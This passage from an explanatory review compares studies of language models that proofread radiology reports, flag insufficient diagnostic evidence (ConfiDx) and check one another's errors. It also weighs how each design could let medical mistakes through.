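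### Checking the text of a report

An easier check is to have a language model proofread the report without seeing the image. Two studies from 2026 reached very different conclusions about how well this works.

Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, planted four kinds of error in 256 reports, for 1,024 altered reports in total. Combining their results for CT, MRI and X-ray gives these detection rates:

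| Planted error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | A lesion moves from the right frontal lobe to the left | 68% | 52% |
| Physical impossibility | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 41% | 31% |
| Contradiction about the diagnosis | A stable cancer becomes "progressive" | 79% | 67% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | An urgent CT scan after normal findings | 78% | 66% |

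The models did worst on impossible findings, which a trainee radiologist should notice immediately. The paper's claim that the models miss more than 90% of them is exaggerated, because that figure includes cases where the model flagged the report but put the error in the wrong category. A radiologist who got the flag would still have looked at the report.

The results may also overstate how well models detect errors, because the researchers scored only reports that contained errors, so a model that flagged every report would have scored 100%. On the other hand, some of the wrong locations may have been impossible to detect, since a report that mentions a lesion's side only once contains nothing to contradict it.

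*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* used 95,582 real reports from a Chinese hospital, of which 4.6% contained an error that a reader could find from the text alone. The researchers compared five models, including GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and chose Qwen3, which flagged 99% of the reports with errors. Of its flags, 90% were correct. On 300 reports with errors, it found and correctly categorised 96% of the errors, while three radiologists did so for 45% to 67%. The model took about six seconds per report, and the radiologists took about a minute.

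The tasks differ enough to explain much of the gap. The Chinese study counted typing mistakes, wrong units and misnumbered conclusions, which a model can find with little medical knowledge. Qwen3 was weaker on contradictions between the findings and the impression. It found 93% of them, but a quarter of its flags were wrong. The study's example of a contradiction is a "clear fracture line" in the findings and no definite fracture in the impression. Noticing that a shift to the right contradicts a large right effusion takes another step of reasoning, and the study doesn't show how often Qwen3 could do that.

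False alarms also become a bigger problem when errors are rarer. Suppose dangerous errors occurred in 0.5% of reports. If a checker looked only for those errors and was otherwise as accurate as Qwen3, about half of its alarms would be false.

Both studies used errors that people had made or planted. As with HIDDEN-RAD2's correction task, these errors may be easier to find than a model's own. *Variation in Verification*, a 2025 study of general reasoning problems, found that stronger models made fewer obvious errors, and that other models often accepted the remaining ones because they were so consistent with the rest of the answer.

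### Saying that the evidence is insufficient

Sometimes the safest impression leaves the diagnosis open. If the findings mention that the right side of the chest is white but don't give the position of the mediastinum, a good draft would note that the position is missing and keep both effusion and collapse as possible diagnoses.

In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models, called ConfiDx, to do this. Some of these researchers also worked on Dual-Inf. They collected official diagnostic criteria for 18 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system, marked the evidence for each criterion in hospital notes, and hid some of the evidence in half the notes. ConfiDx had to name the most likely disease, give the evidence, decide whether the note met the criteria, and explain what was missing. In one example, it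 diagnosed acute liver failure but warned that the note didn't rule out earlier cirrhosis, so a sudden worsening of cirrhosis was also possible.

The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight models with about 70 billion parameters. These are the results for the best of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1:

| Task | Score on diseases seen in training | Score on new diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising insufficient evidence | 0.658 | About 0.47 (average of the four models) |
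| Explaining what was missing | 0.245 | 0.187 |

Before the training, the same model scored only 0.057 at recognising insufficient evidence in the first group. ConfiDx was much better at detecting that evidence was missing than at identifying which evidence was missing. A clinician can't work out which test to order from a warning that reads only "uncertain".

The commercial models did better than one might expect from these figures. On 20 published case reports, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and the full DeepSeek-R1 correctly judged whether the evidence was sufficient in 45% to 65% of cases, compared with 80% to 90% for the ConfiDx models. However, they were given the true diagnosis and the criteria, and 20 cases are too few for a precise comparison.

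In another test, medical experts diagnosed 200 cases, ConfiDx saw their diagnoses and gave its own, and the experts then reconsidered. Working with ConfiDx improved their recognition of uncertainty by 10.7% but hardly changed their diagnostic accuracy. The published counts for one group of experts suggest a missed opportunity:

| Expert's first diagnosis | ConfiDx agreed | ConfiDx disagreed |
|---|---|---|
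| Correct (162 cases) | 148 | 14 |
| Wrong (38 cases) | 10 | 28 |

The expert was wrong in two thirds of the cases (28 of 42) where ConfiDx's answer differed from theirs, and right in 94% of the cases where the answers matched. A differing answer was therefore a useful sign that the expert might be wrong, even though ConfiDx's answer may have been wrong too.

The method depends on official criteria, and Zhou and colleagues left out diseases without clear ones. Radiologists have no agreed checklist for most of what they write in an impression. Doubt can also arise when no evidence is hidden. In Radiopaedia's case of an effusion over a collapsed lung, the findings were complete but conflicting.

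### Which mistakes would get through?

No study has compared these designs on the same impressions, but we can compare how each could fail:

| Design | What it covers | How false medical knowledge gets in | What happens if a finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKG engine | Three diseases | Through the hand-written graph and rules | The error carries through to the conclusion |
| Dual-Inf | Whatever the language model has learned | Through the model's recall of expected findings | The error carries through, unless it clashes with other findings |
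| CogRad | Chest X-rays | Through training on past reports | It reads the image itself, but can misread it twice |
| Text checkers | Most kinds of report | Through the checking model's training | They notice only if the rest of the text conflicts with it |
| ConfiDx | 18 diseases tested, 12 of them in training | Through the criteria and the marked-up notes | The error can make weak evidence look sufficient |

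Only a check against the image can catch a finding that is wrong but consistent with the rest of the report. The evidence is weakest for this kind of check. CogRad's components all use the same program to read the image, so neither the writer nor the Verifier can detect a shift that the program misses.

A check can be much less useful when the checker shares the model's mistakes, even though it looks just as careful. Suppose a model makes ten dangerous errors in 1,000 drafts, and a checker misses 10% of them at random. On average, one error gets through. If the checker instead shares the misunderstanding behind five of the errors, it misses all five and 10% of the rest, so an average of 5.5 get through.

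Using a different company's model as the checker should help, but it is hard to say how much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found this pattern across two kinds of automated judge.

The results in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) look more encouraging. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether research and coding work met a list of requirements, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% and 20.6% on average. But a low overlap doesn't prove that the errors were independent. If two checkers were each wrong 10% of the time independently, they would share about 5% of their combined errors. None of these three studies was about medicine.

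The CKG engine avoids shared mistakes more convincingly because its rules don't come from a language model's training. A hospital could get this advantage without building a whole graph. If the mediastinum has shifted towards the white side, for example, a rule could flag any impression of a large effusion that doesn't mention volume loss. An ordinary program could apply the rule to every draft, and a radiologist could read the rule and correct it. The rule should flag drafts rather than reject them, because some patients have both an effusion and a collapsed lung. The program would also need a reliable way to extract the direction of the shift from the findings, and it wouldn't help with the many diagnoses that have no rule.
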